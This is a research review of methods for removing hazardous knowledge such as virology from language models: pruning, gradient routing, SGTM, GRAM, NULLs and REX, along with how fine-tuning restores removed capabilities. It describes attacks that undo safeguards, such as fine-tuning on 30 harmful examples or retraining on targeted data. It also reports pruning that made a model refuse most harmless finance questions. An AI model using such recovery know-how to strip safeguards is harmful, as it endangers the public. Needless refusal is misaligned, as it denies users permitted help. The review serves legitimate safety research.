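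Li, Sun and Weng (2025) used selective pruning as a baseline for removing mathematics and coding in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, and concluded that it can harm a model's overall capabilities. In a small Gemma model, for example, they found two neurons that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. They preferred a method that deletes nothing and instead checks the activations while the model runs, replacing the answer with an error message if they fall in the region typical of the unwanted skill. On most tasks this lowered the target skill by over 80% and other skills by less than 10%. But like gating, it is a run-time check, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

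### Why pruned concepts come back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) present the most direct challenge to pruning in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked all the neurons in each model by how distinctively each one responded to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

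In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the deletion lowered the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed names and false alarms. Two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915.

Neurons that had responded to related things tended to take over the concept. One originally responded most to a mixed group of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes its strongest responses included "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded strongly to "Maltese", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The concept also moved from the last layer towards the middle of the network.

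Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron serves several concepts. A pruning method that protects general performance has to keep such neurons, as it kept B in the example, and they make the removed concept easier to relearn in later training. A network can also hold several partial versions of the same information, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does nothing to keep a concept in one place.

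The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about hazardous knowledge, though. The original fine-tuning had lasted only three passes, so relearning the task in two was not much faster. The experiment also didn't include a pruned model that had never learned the task, so some of the recovery may just be new learning. In another of the models, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. That makes it doubtful that the ranking had found the neurons that mattered most. But even the randomly pruned model exceeded its original score after eight passes. Lo and colleagues make a good case that networks can work around deleted neurons, but a developer can't learn from their results how much a hidden remnant of the concept helps relearning.

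### A shared mechanism for harmful responses

Much larger models, and much smaller cuts, appear in work by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They pruned individual weights instead of whole neurons. For each weight $w$ they computed

$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives a harmful response a high probability. The product estimates what would happen to $\mathcal{L}$ if $w$ were zero. A strongly negative value means that the weight helps to produce the response. They computed this on 412 harmful responses, set aside any weight that was also important for ordinary instructions, and changed the remaining top-ranked weights to zero.

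These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. In the hardest test, the researchers disabled the models' refusals and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. On requests from a separate dataset, pruning lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.67 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.46. Both had scored about 0.65 without pruning on a similar set of requests. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

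The weights were also largely the same for different kinds of harm. When Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using only requests for malware, the pruned models also became much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The pruned weights had almost no overlap with the weights that mattered for trivia questions.

This separation between harmful responses and general ability seems to come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues pruned the open model OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training, each time allowing trivia accuracy to fall by up to 10 points. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version fine-tuned on demonstrations and by 94.1% after the next stage, preference training with DPO. The separation was also cleaner in larger models, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tried, with 1.5 billion parameters,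 showed none.

These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to find capabilities in identifiable parts of a model, but the pruned weights do not hold the hazardous knowledge. The pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, although many of the restored answers looked like real instructions but had little usable content. Zeroed weights also stay in the file, and further training can give them new values. For a developer who wants to withhold virology knowledge, this kind of pruning is closer to a deeper version of refusal training than to removal.

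Orgad and colleagues also applied the same method to factual knowledge, which matters more for such a developer, but it did not remove that knowledge selectively. As accuracy on trivia questions fell, the unrelated ability to produce harmful text fell roughly in step in all three models. Trivia covers every subject at once, so a narrow field might separate better, but nothing in their results suggests that facts are stored in a small, separate set of weights.

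Pruning also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2.3% to 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models still answered most of these questions, often after an apology. Orgad and colleagues describe the work as a source of insight, not as a defence that developers could deploy.

### Which capabilities break and which return

The evidence for specialized neurons is better for skills than for facts. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen2.5 models built for mathematics or coding, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on everyday dialogue and reading comprehension. Deleting the top-scoring 5% nearly eliminated the models' ability in their speciality, and deleting about 10% eliminated it. Their answers in dialogue and reading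 comprehension stayed fairly close to those of the original models.

Siam and colleagues did not fine-tune these collapsed models. They wanted to make models smaller, so they tested recovery after deleting the neurons least related to the speciality. With 35% of the neurons gone, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model dropped from 94.5% to 57.9% on school-level problems, and two passes over about 7,500 training problems brought it back to 73.8%. The larger coding model went from 85.4% to 43.3% and back to 68.3%. Across all four models, fine-tuning recovered between 43% and 59% of the lost performance. A developer of a restricted variant would want to know whether a model recovers as well after losing its most specialized neurons.

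Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) followed recovery for longer in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed whole layers from four small models, choosing mainly the ones that changed their input least. They were not targeting any particular capability, but mathematics and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program) collapsed in every model. They then trained the pruned models on an even mixture of six kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept after the cut, after 1 million tokens of this training, and after 4.48 million.

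| Model (layers removed) | Function calling: cut, 1M, 4.48M | Mathematics: cut, 1M, 4.48M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (2 of 16) | 0, 88, 90 | 7, 38, 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (7 of 28) | 0, 54, 62 | 0, 21, 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B (4 of 24) | 5, 93, 77 | 6, 15, 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B (2 of 16) | 4, 97, 98 | 2, 21, 37 |

Function calling came back quickly, probably because much of the damage was to format. Right after pruning, only 6% of Llama's attempts at a function call were readable as one. Mathematics returned slowly and was still well below its original level at the end, but it made up only about a sixth of the training data. When Dhoka and colleagues devoted about 60% of a 1-million-token budget to mathematics, OLMo-2 recovered 35% of its original mathematics score instead of 21%. Someone trying to restore one capability would concentrate the training data on it in the same way.

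These figures may also overstate recovery. The unpruned model generated the answers used in training, and someone with only the restricted variant would not have that model. The training data closely resembled the tests, too.

Dhoka and colleagues warn that short recovery trials can mislead. They used trials of up to 300,000 tokens to predict how far each capability would eventually return. For SmolLM2, the trials suggested that mathematics would gain only about 4% of its original score, but it reached 34% with longer training. A developer who tests a restricted variant with only a short trial could easily mistake a capability that returns slowly for one that doesn't return.

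Cutting layers also weakened the models' safeguards. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before the cut and 29% to 51% after it. A developer who combines pruning with refusal training would therefore have to retest refusals after the cut.

### Using existing experts as the unit

A mixture-of-experts model looks like a better candidate, because it already consists of separate parts and the router's choices show which of them the model uses. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite handled most of the tokens in the hazardous text from WMDP. Jin and colleagues' premise that hazardous knowledge is mixed across all the experts could still be true, because an expert that the router often picks for virology may be picked just as often for ordinary biology, and the less-used experts may also hold some of the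 knowledge.

Zhuang and colleagues studied why ordinary unlearning works so badly on such models, but did not delete these experts. One standard method lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on hazardous questions from 41.9% to 29.5%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%, which is close to guessing. As training went on, the router sent hazardous text to different experts. The training then damaged those experts, which had little to do with the subject, while the ones that held the knowledge fell out of use and changed little. Freezing the router did not help, because its choice in one layer depends on the output of the layer before, which was still changing.

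Their remedy, SEUF (Selected Expert Unlearning Framework), works in three steps.

1. Run the model on the forget set and find the experts that are most active on it.
2. Freeze everything except those experts and the routers that select them.
3. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, with an extra term in the loss that keeps the router sending hazardous text to the chosen experts.

SEUF changes only 0.06% of the parameters. Zhuang and colleagues report that it gives up to 35% better general performance and up to 5% better forgetting than the same unlearning methods used alone. This is a real improvement for mixture-of-experts models, but SEUF is still a form of unlearning. The selected experts stay in the released file, and a developer has the same reasons to worry about relearning as with RMU.

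### When pruning can work

Pruning an ordinary model has a good chance of working when the target capability depends on neurons or weights that little else uses. Recognizing rockets meets that condition, as does answering harmful requests, at least in larger models with thorough safety training. Coding partly meets it, since the first cuts do little damage to other abilities but later ones damage all of them. The only direct test on factual knowledge had poor results, and a hazardous subject like virology consists largely of facts, many of them shared with medicine.

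The developer also needs data that cleanly represents the target capability. Pochinkov and Schoots had large collections of code. A capability such as planning a cyberattack is harder to represent with a collection of text, and anything missing from the forget set has no influence on which neurons the method deletes.

A developer who meets these conditions can get real value from pruning a hosted model, but the case for pruning an open-weight release is unproven. Recovery was often incomplete, and mathematics in particular was slow to return, which counts in pruning's favor. But the researchers in those experiments had removed a large share of the whole network, so part of the lasting loss may reflect a smaller and generally weaker model. None of them removed knowledge of a hazardous subject and then measured how fast the pruned model regained it, compared with a model learning it for the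 first time. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that a pruned model resists fine-tuning any better than an unlearned one.

The OLMo results suggest a way forward, because the harmful-response mechanism became separable only through training. A developer could deliberately train a model to concentrate a capability in parts set aside for deletion. Gradient routing is designed to do this during pretraining, and REX is designed to do it afterwards with added experts.

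## The case for building removable modules during pretraining

Pruning a capability requires finding where it ended up in the network after ordinary training. A developer can instead choose the location before pretraining, train the model so that text on a hazardous subject changes mainly one small part of the network, and delete that part at the end. If this works, one pretraining run produces both the full model and the restricted variant.

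### How gradient routing works

The basic technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. When a model trains on a piece of text, it first predicts the text (the forward pass). An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss and computes how each weight should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and adds an adjustable multiplier to connections in the backward pass. For a training example $z$, the modified gradient at a value $v$ inside the network is

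$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v},$$

where $L$ is the loss, the sum runs over the values $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$, and $\alpha_{(v,u)}(z)$ is the multiplier that the developer has chosen for that connection and that example. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the example teaches nothing through that connection to the weights that come before it, although the model still uses those weights to make its prediction.

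Cloud and colleagues turned this into a removal method with three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate.

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers before training.
2. Train the whole model, but on chosen tokens in the forget set, reduce or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers. The new neurons then do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, and train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

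The first test of routing used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the total. When all of these stories were labeled, a filtered model, trained without the labeled stories, resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, the routed model did better than the filtered one, both right after its removable module was deleted and after retraining on 64 of the forget stories. The routed model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

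A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. A short round of training on general text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology documents. Its loss remained 0.18 higher on virology text than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on general text. Retraining on two documents is a very mild attack, so the test provides little evidence about tamper resistance. The gap on virology text was almost as large (0.17) when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted neurons had held information about more than those tokens.

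### Absorption

The same thing happened in a simpler experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model and, whenever it had to predict the word "California", updated only the weights feeding one particular number in its internal state. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the updates for those words.

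They call this effect absorption and propose an explanation. Training on the routed examples builds useful features in the chosen part of the network. These features also help the model predict related, unrouted text. Because the model makes smaller errors on that text, training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere.

Much of the case for removable modules depends on absorption, meaning that what the network learns from hazardous documents the labels missed goes mostly into the part the developer will delete. A developer could use the same labels to filter out hazardous text, which is simpler, but the whole network would then learn from every hazardous document the filter missed.

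### SGTM and its three kinds of text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). The developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget set. Their weights are written $\theta_f$, and all the other weights $\theta_r$. The training text comes in three kinds, each with its own rule.

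| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ |
| Unlabelled | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ |
| Labelled as retain | $\theta_r$, with $\theta_f$ set to 0 | $\theta_r$ |

For forget text, SGTM computes all the gradients as usual and then replaces the gradient for $\theta_r$ with zero before updating the weights:

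$$(\nabla_{\theta_f} L,\; \nabla_{\theta_r} L) \;\longrightarrow\; (\nabla_{\theta_f} L,\; 0).$$

The original method blocked the signal partway through the backward pass instead. This distorted the gradients of the weights that were supposed to learn and still let hazardous text update some of the other weights.

The rule for retain text prepares the model for the deletion by training the rest of the network to work without $\theta_f$. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to 0. These heads and neurons then contribute nothing, so the developer can leave them out of a released file.

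Only text that is almost certainly harmless should go into the retain group. *Selective modularity: a research agenda*, a forum post on this line of work, warns that training the reduced model on badly labelled data could teach it the harmful capability directly. Shilov and colleagues accordingly put only 10% to 25% of the harmless text in this group and left the rest unlabelled, along with any forget text that had not been identified.

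To see where missed text goes, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set. They turned off all the rules and measured how strongly different texts would change each set of weights. As absorption predicts, Spanish stories mainly changed $\theta_f$ and English stories mainly changed $\theta_r$, even without labels to direct the updates. The result for $\theta_r$ was less clear, because both languages produced updates of similar size there. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, but they have not tested this.

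### Removing Spanish, then biology

For the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of stories. Only 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer belonged to $\theta_f$. They varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabelled. With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as SGTM did. When any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the SGTM model's English was somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

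They also measured how much the model had learned from the missed text. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of it without any masking. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. The figure stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish missed, and it was lower in larger models. However, the models had only 8 million to 64 million parameters, and Spanish is about as easy to tell apart from English as any target could be, whereas virology and ordinary medicine share most of their vocabulary.

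The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table gives each method's compute penalty. A 38% penalty on a subject means the model is as good at that subject as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute, so the penalty should be high for biology, the subject being removed, and low for everything else. The last column gives the amount of biology text needed to bring the model back to the level of a model that never lost biology.

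| Method | Penalty: general knowledge | Penalty: medicine, chemistry, environment | Penalty: biology | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 5–6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

The paper gives SGTM's general penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The filtered models have negative penalties because the saved compute was used to train them on more general text.

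The recovery figures are the strongest evidence in the paper. The training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed about two thirds of that amount to restore what SGTM had removed, but only about a tenth to undo RMU. Anyone with enough biology text to reverse SGTM, and the means to train on it, has much of what they would need to teach a model the subject from scratch.

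One objection is that SGTM produced a slightly worse model, which might simply learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues tested this by attacking filtered models whose training they had stopped when general performance matched SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its performance on biology improved faster at first, though, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

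SGTM has a bigger problem for a developer who also wants the full version. Before deletion, the model in the main test was already bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because such a small part of the network had to learn nearly all of it. A looser version, which let biology text update some of the shared weights, reduced this penalty to 30%, so a vetted laboratory would much prefer it. After deletion, the looser version's biology penalty was 88%, somewhat lower than filtering achieved.

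### GRAM

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM so that both versions would work well. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a group of extra neurons to the MLP in every layer, and these groups together form the subject's module. In their main test, the ordinary part of each MLP, which they call the core, was 6,400 neurons wide, and each of the four modules was 640 wide. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on, as in the earlier gating formula.

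For text on a restricted subject such as virology, the model predicts with the core and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module, but it updates the general weights, including the core and the attention heads, only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. In the main test, this probability was 0.5, so the general weights were frozen for half of the virology batches. In Anthropic's shorter description of GRAM, they are always frozen, which corresponds to a probability of 0.

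Training on general text always updates the general weights. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ (0.2 in the main test), it also updates one randomly chosen module. This trains the general weights to work both with and without modules. When the researchers left this step out in a small test, switching a module on made the model noticeably worse at general text. When they included a module every time, the general weights came to depend on the modules, and the model performed worse without them.

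### The compute ratio

GRAM's results come as compute ratios, which put SGTM's penalties on a slightly different footing. Roland and colleagues first train an ordinary model on all the data, and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. They fit a curve

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen to match the record. Reading the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of steps. For a model $M$ with loss $\ell(M)$ on the subject, and the ordinary model $B$ with final loss $\ell(B)$, the compute ratio is

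$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell(M))}{L^{-1}(\ell(B))}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a variant without virology predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 40,000 steps. The variant's compute ratio on virology is 0.4. A perfect restricted variant would have a ratio of at least 1 on everything it should keep and 0 on everything it should lose.

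In practice no method gets near 0, since a model never trained on virology papers can still predict much of one from grammar and general science. A ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean 60% of the knowledge is gone, because models learn fastest early in training.

Freezing the general weights on more of the restricted batches removes more of the capability but also leaves the full model weaker. In tests on children's stories, never updating the general weights on restricted topics gave a ratio of 0.69 on those topics after deletion and 0.88 with the module on. Always updating them gave 0.89 and 1.04. Roland and colleagues recommend updating the general weights for 30% to 50% of the restricted batches.

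### GRAM against filtering, unlearning and LoRA

The story test used a model with 26 million parameters and four removable topics, such as alien encounters. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models and with two other methods that produce several variants with less compute. The first, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted text. The second, the LoRA method, trains a base model without the restricted topics, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter on each topic.

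| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt. LoRA removed the most but performed worst on general stories.

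The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on real text. The training data combined 16 billion tokens of general text (web pages, code and scientific papers) with about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialist code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so a model could not do better on virology just by learning what a paper looks like.

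Here GRAM and LoRA both roughly matched filtering on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. Each needed the compute of one training run, while filtering needed that of five. Switching GRAM's virology module back on restored the virology ratio to 0.98. In a few sample sentences, deleting a module mostly made specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" harder to predict, with little change for ordinary words.

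The short fine-tuning attack mentioned earlier used about half a million tokens from each removed subject, equal to about 1.3% of that subject's pretraining text. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all held up well and to a similar degree, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The SGTM test is more informative for an open-weight release because it continued fine-tuning until the model had fully recovered the knowledge. The GRAM result shows that a small amount of data isn't enough to restore the removed knowledge, but not how much would be.

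### LoRA modules as a removable alternative

LoRA's good results matter because it is a much simpler way to build removable modules. The public version is just the base model, which never learned from the text that the filter caught, so it cannot contain traces left behind by a deletion. A developer could also add an adapter for a new subject later without changing the base model, provided that the subject was filtered out at the start.

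The shape of the modules doesn't seem to matter much. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues trained adapters the GRAM way and GRAM's extra neurons the LoRA way. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

GRAM's advantage over LoRA has also shrunk. The conference abstract for an earlier version of the method, then called GR-MoE, claimed that it preserves capabilities better than LoRA, but the July 2026 paper finds the two comparable on realistic data. Roland and colleagues point out that their setting favours adapters, since each subject had little text and the model trained on it in a single short phase. With much more text on a subject, an adapter could run out of capacity.

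A module can also be too small to hold all the hazardous knowledge. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for routing, acknowledges that this would force the model to store some of the knowledge outside the module.

### Sixteen variants from one run

Roland and colleagues found two situations in which GRAM did better than LoRA. One is when a user should have access to several restricted subjects at once. With four modules that can each be on or off, a single GRAM training run gives $2^4 = 16$ variants, while filtering would need sixteen runs. Virology performance stayed the same when the researchers switched on all four modules, even though the model had never trained in that state. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category.

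The published comparisons cover the model with no modules, with each module alone and with all four. The remaining ten combinations probably work as well, but Roland and colleagues have not reported results for them.

This flexibility is worth less for open weights than for hosted models. A developer that hosts its model can give each customer a different combination of modules. But if a developer publishes one file with the virology module and another with the cybersecurity module, anyone can download both. Since the two files would share the same core, someone could also copy a module from one into the other. A developer would usually publish only the version with no modules, and LoRA can produce that version just as well.

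### Half the labels missing

The other situation, in which some labels are missing, is more important for a public release. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and then trained models with 400 million parameters. The filter and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so their base models learned from half of the hazardous text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole network on it.

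After the deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two. GRAM's stronger removal repeats, on realistic subjects, the advantage that SGTM had with unlabelled Spanish, and Roland and colleagues also attribute it to absorption.

This is the best argument for choosing GRAM over LoRA, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers got a good result only after shrinking the core slightly and making each module about an eighth of its usual relative size. More seriously, they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as discussions of viruses that avoid the usual technical terms. If the labelled text contains almost nothing like the missed text, the module may have no features that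 could absorb it. Roland and colleagues say they have not yet studied such errors.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the method works in larger models, Roland and colleagues used it to train models at seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, with proportionally more data for larger models. At each size, they compared GRAM and LoRA with a model trained on data filtered to keep only general text and virology.

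Both methods stayed close to filtering at every model size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, so a large restricted variant was further behind its unrestricted counterpart than a small one was. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, which it can learn just as well elsewhere, while a large model also learns things that are only in the virology papers.

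Larger variants also recovered less after fine-tuning, partly because the attacker had about half a million tokens regardless of the model's size. That was roughly a fifth of the pretraining text on each subject for the smallest model, but about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who scaled up the data along with the model might not have found the capabilities any harder to recover in the larger models.

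The compute ratio also has a limitation, which Roland and colleagues acknowledge. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the subjects removed from them. A ratio that falls with size means that the variant is further behind an increasingly capable model. The absolute level matters more when deciding whether to publish the weights, since an attacker can use whatever capabilities the variant still has.

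The evidence is also weaker for the largest models. Roland and colleagues did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM retained virology suspiciously well at 5 billion. They attribute this to a change in how they combined batches at that size, which made the modules learn faster than intended.

### NULLs

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) present a different method, developed at the same time, with a similar goal. They object that gradient routing needs separate neurons for every source a developer might want to remove. This works for four subjects but is impossible for millions of documents. They also worry that gradient routing stops the model from learning what several sources have in common, although GRAM's partial freezing addresses some of this concern.

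Their models, called NULLs, have a shared set of neurons that is always on and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source switches on its own small random selection from the pool. In one test, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for any one article. The method does not mask gradients. Training on other articles interferes much more with the shared neurons than with an article's own sinks, so the sinks learn that article's particular facts first. After that, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from.

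The removal was precise. Without an article's sinks, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in that article and kept the ones that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the text, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. Fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps.

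The precision can be a drawback for hazardous capabilities. Most of what a virologist knows appears in many papers, and NULLs are built to keep knowledge that many sources share. To make virology removable, a developer would have to decide before training to treat the whole field as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the books.

The experiments also used gating. To "remove" an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article, but left the original sinks in the file. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can permanently zero the neurons instead, and an open-weight release would need this. Each sink neuron in the Wikipedia model serves about 75,000 articles, so zeroing them would also slightly damage many other sources, though the researchers don't report how much.

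### What is still missing

None of these methods has been tested at close to frontier scale. GRAM's largest run had 5 billion parameters, about 4% the size of gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a real training pipeline would take a lot of effort and add complexity that developers may not want.

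They also measured only how well the models predict text. This usually tracks performance on actual tasks, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a variant would still help someone planning an attack. Shilov and colleagues had the same difficulty because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP.

Instruction tuning is also untested, because all these experiments used raw text predictors. This further training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, could strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. It would also have to work for the version without modules, which is the one the public gets.

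Roland and colleagues ask how GRAM differs from LoRA, and caution that GRAM's two advantages come from isolated experiments and may not hold in general.

In the comments on their LessWrong post, a reader asked whether this would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves or learn it from documents a user supplies. Someone replied that a developer could watch for such documents, and that making an attacker supply them is at least no worse than having the model know the material. Monitoring only works for hosted models. The second point also applies to open weights, but it gets weaker as models get better at learning from what they read. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect SGTM to be vulnerable to attackers who supply the missing information, and see it as one layer of defence among several.

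Finally, the developer has to pick the subjects for removable modules before pretraining starts. Anyone who discovers a hazardous capability later would have to build a removable module for it then.

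## Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) adds new experts to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model and trains the model to rely on them for one hazardous subject, so the developer can leave them out of the public version.

Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published the method in October 2026. They applied it to three open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. These have 26 to 35 billion parameters, at least five times as many as the largest model trained with GRAM. They removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from each model in separate experiments, for six cases in total. The three models are not fully independent, because Intern-S2 is a science-focused model made by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3.5, according to InternLM's *Intern S2 Preview*.

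### Copying the experts

Each layer of Qwen3.5 has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. REX first runs the original model on hazardous text and on general text, and computes for every expert $i$

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

where $f_i^{\text{harm}}$ and $f_i^{\text{std}}$ are the shares of hazardous and general tokens for which the router picks that expert. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference, together with their rows in the router. The subtraction passes over experts that are busy with everything. An expert picked for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones would lose out to an expert picked for 12% and 2%.

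Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for choosing experts this way. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, they observed that text a developer wants a model to forget often activates a small subset of experts disproportionately, and that other text may activate the same experts much less. But frequent activation doesn't prove that an expert stores the knowledge to be forgotten.

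After copying experts, REX keeps the originals in the model but weakens them. For Qwen3.5 and biology, it scales them by 0.5. Jin and colleagues explain this as a compromise, because at full strength the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

### Training the two groups apart

The next stage uses gradient masking, as SGTM does. Hazardous text can update only the copies, general text can update only the original experts, and both can update the router. Attention and the other shared parts of the network stay frozen. On general text, REX also sets the router scores of the copies to minus infinity, so the router uses only the original experts. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, they should gradually lose their knowledge of it. Developers normally try to prevent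 this kind of forgetting when they train a model on new data.

Two extra terms in the loss steer the router. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies. On hazardous text, the first term is

$$\lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z),$$

and on general text it is

$$\lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s).$$

The constants $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of the penalty. For Qwen3.5 and biology, $\tau_h$ is 0.75 and $\tau_s$ is 0.02. The penalty therefore applies when the copies get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text.

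A copy with very little weight can still be among the eight experts that the router picks. The second term deals with this on general text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big).$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any copy, $s_K$ is the lowest score that would still get an original expert picked, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once every copy scores at least $\delta$ below $s_K$. The copies must score this low in the finished model because the minus-infinity rule applies only during training.

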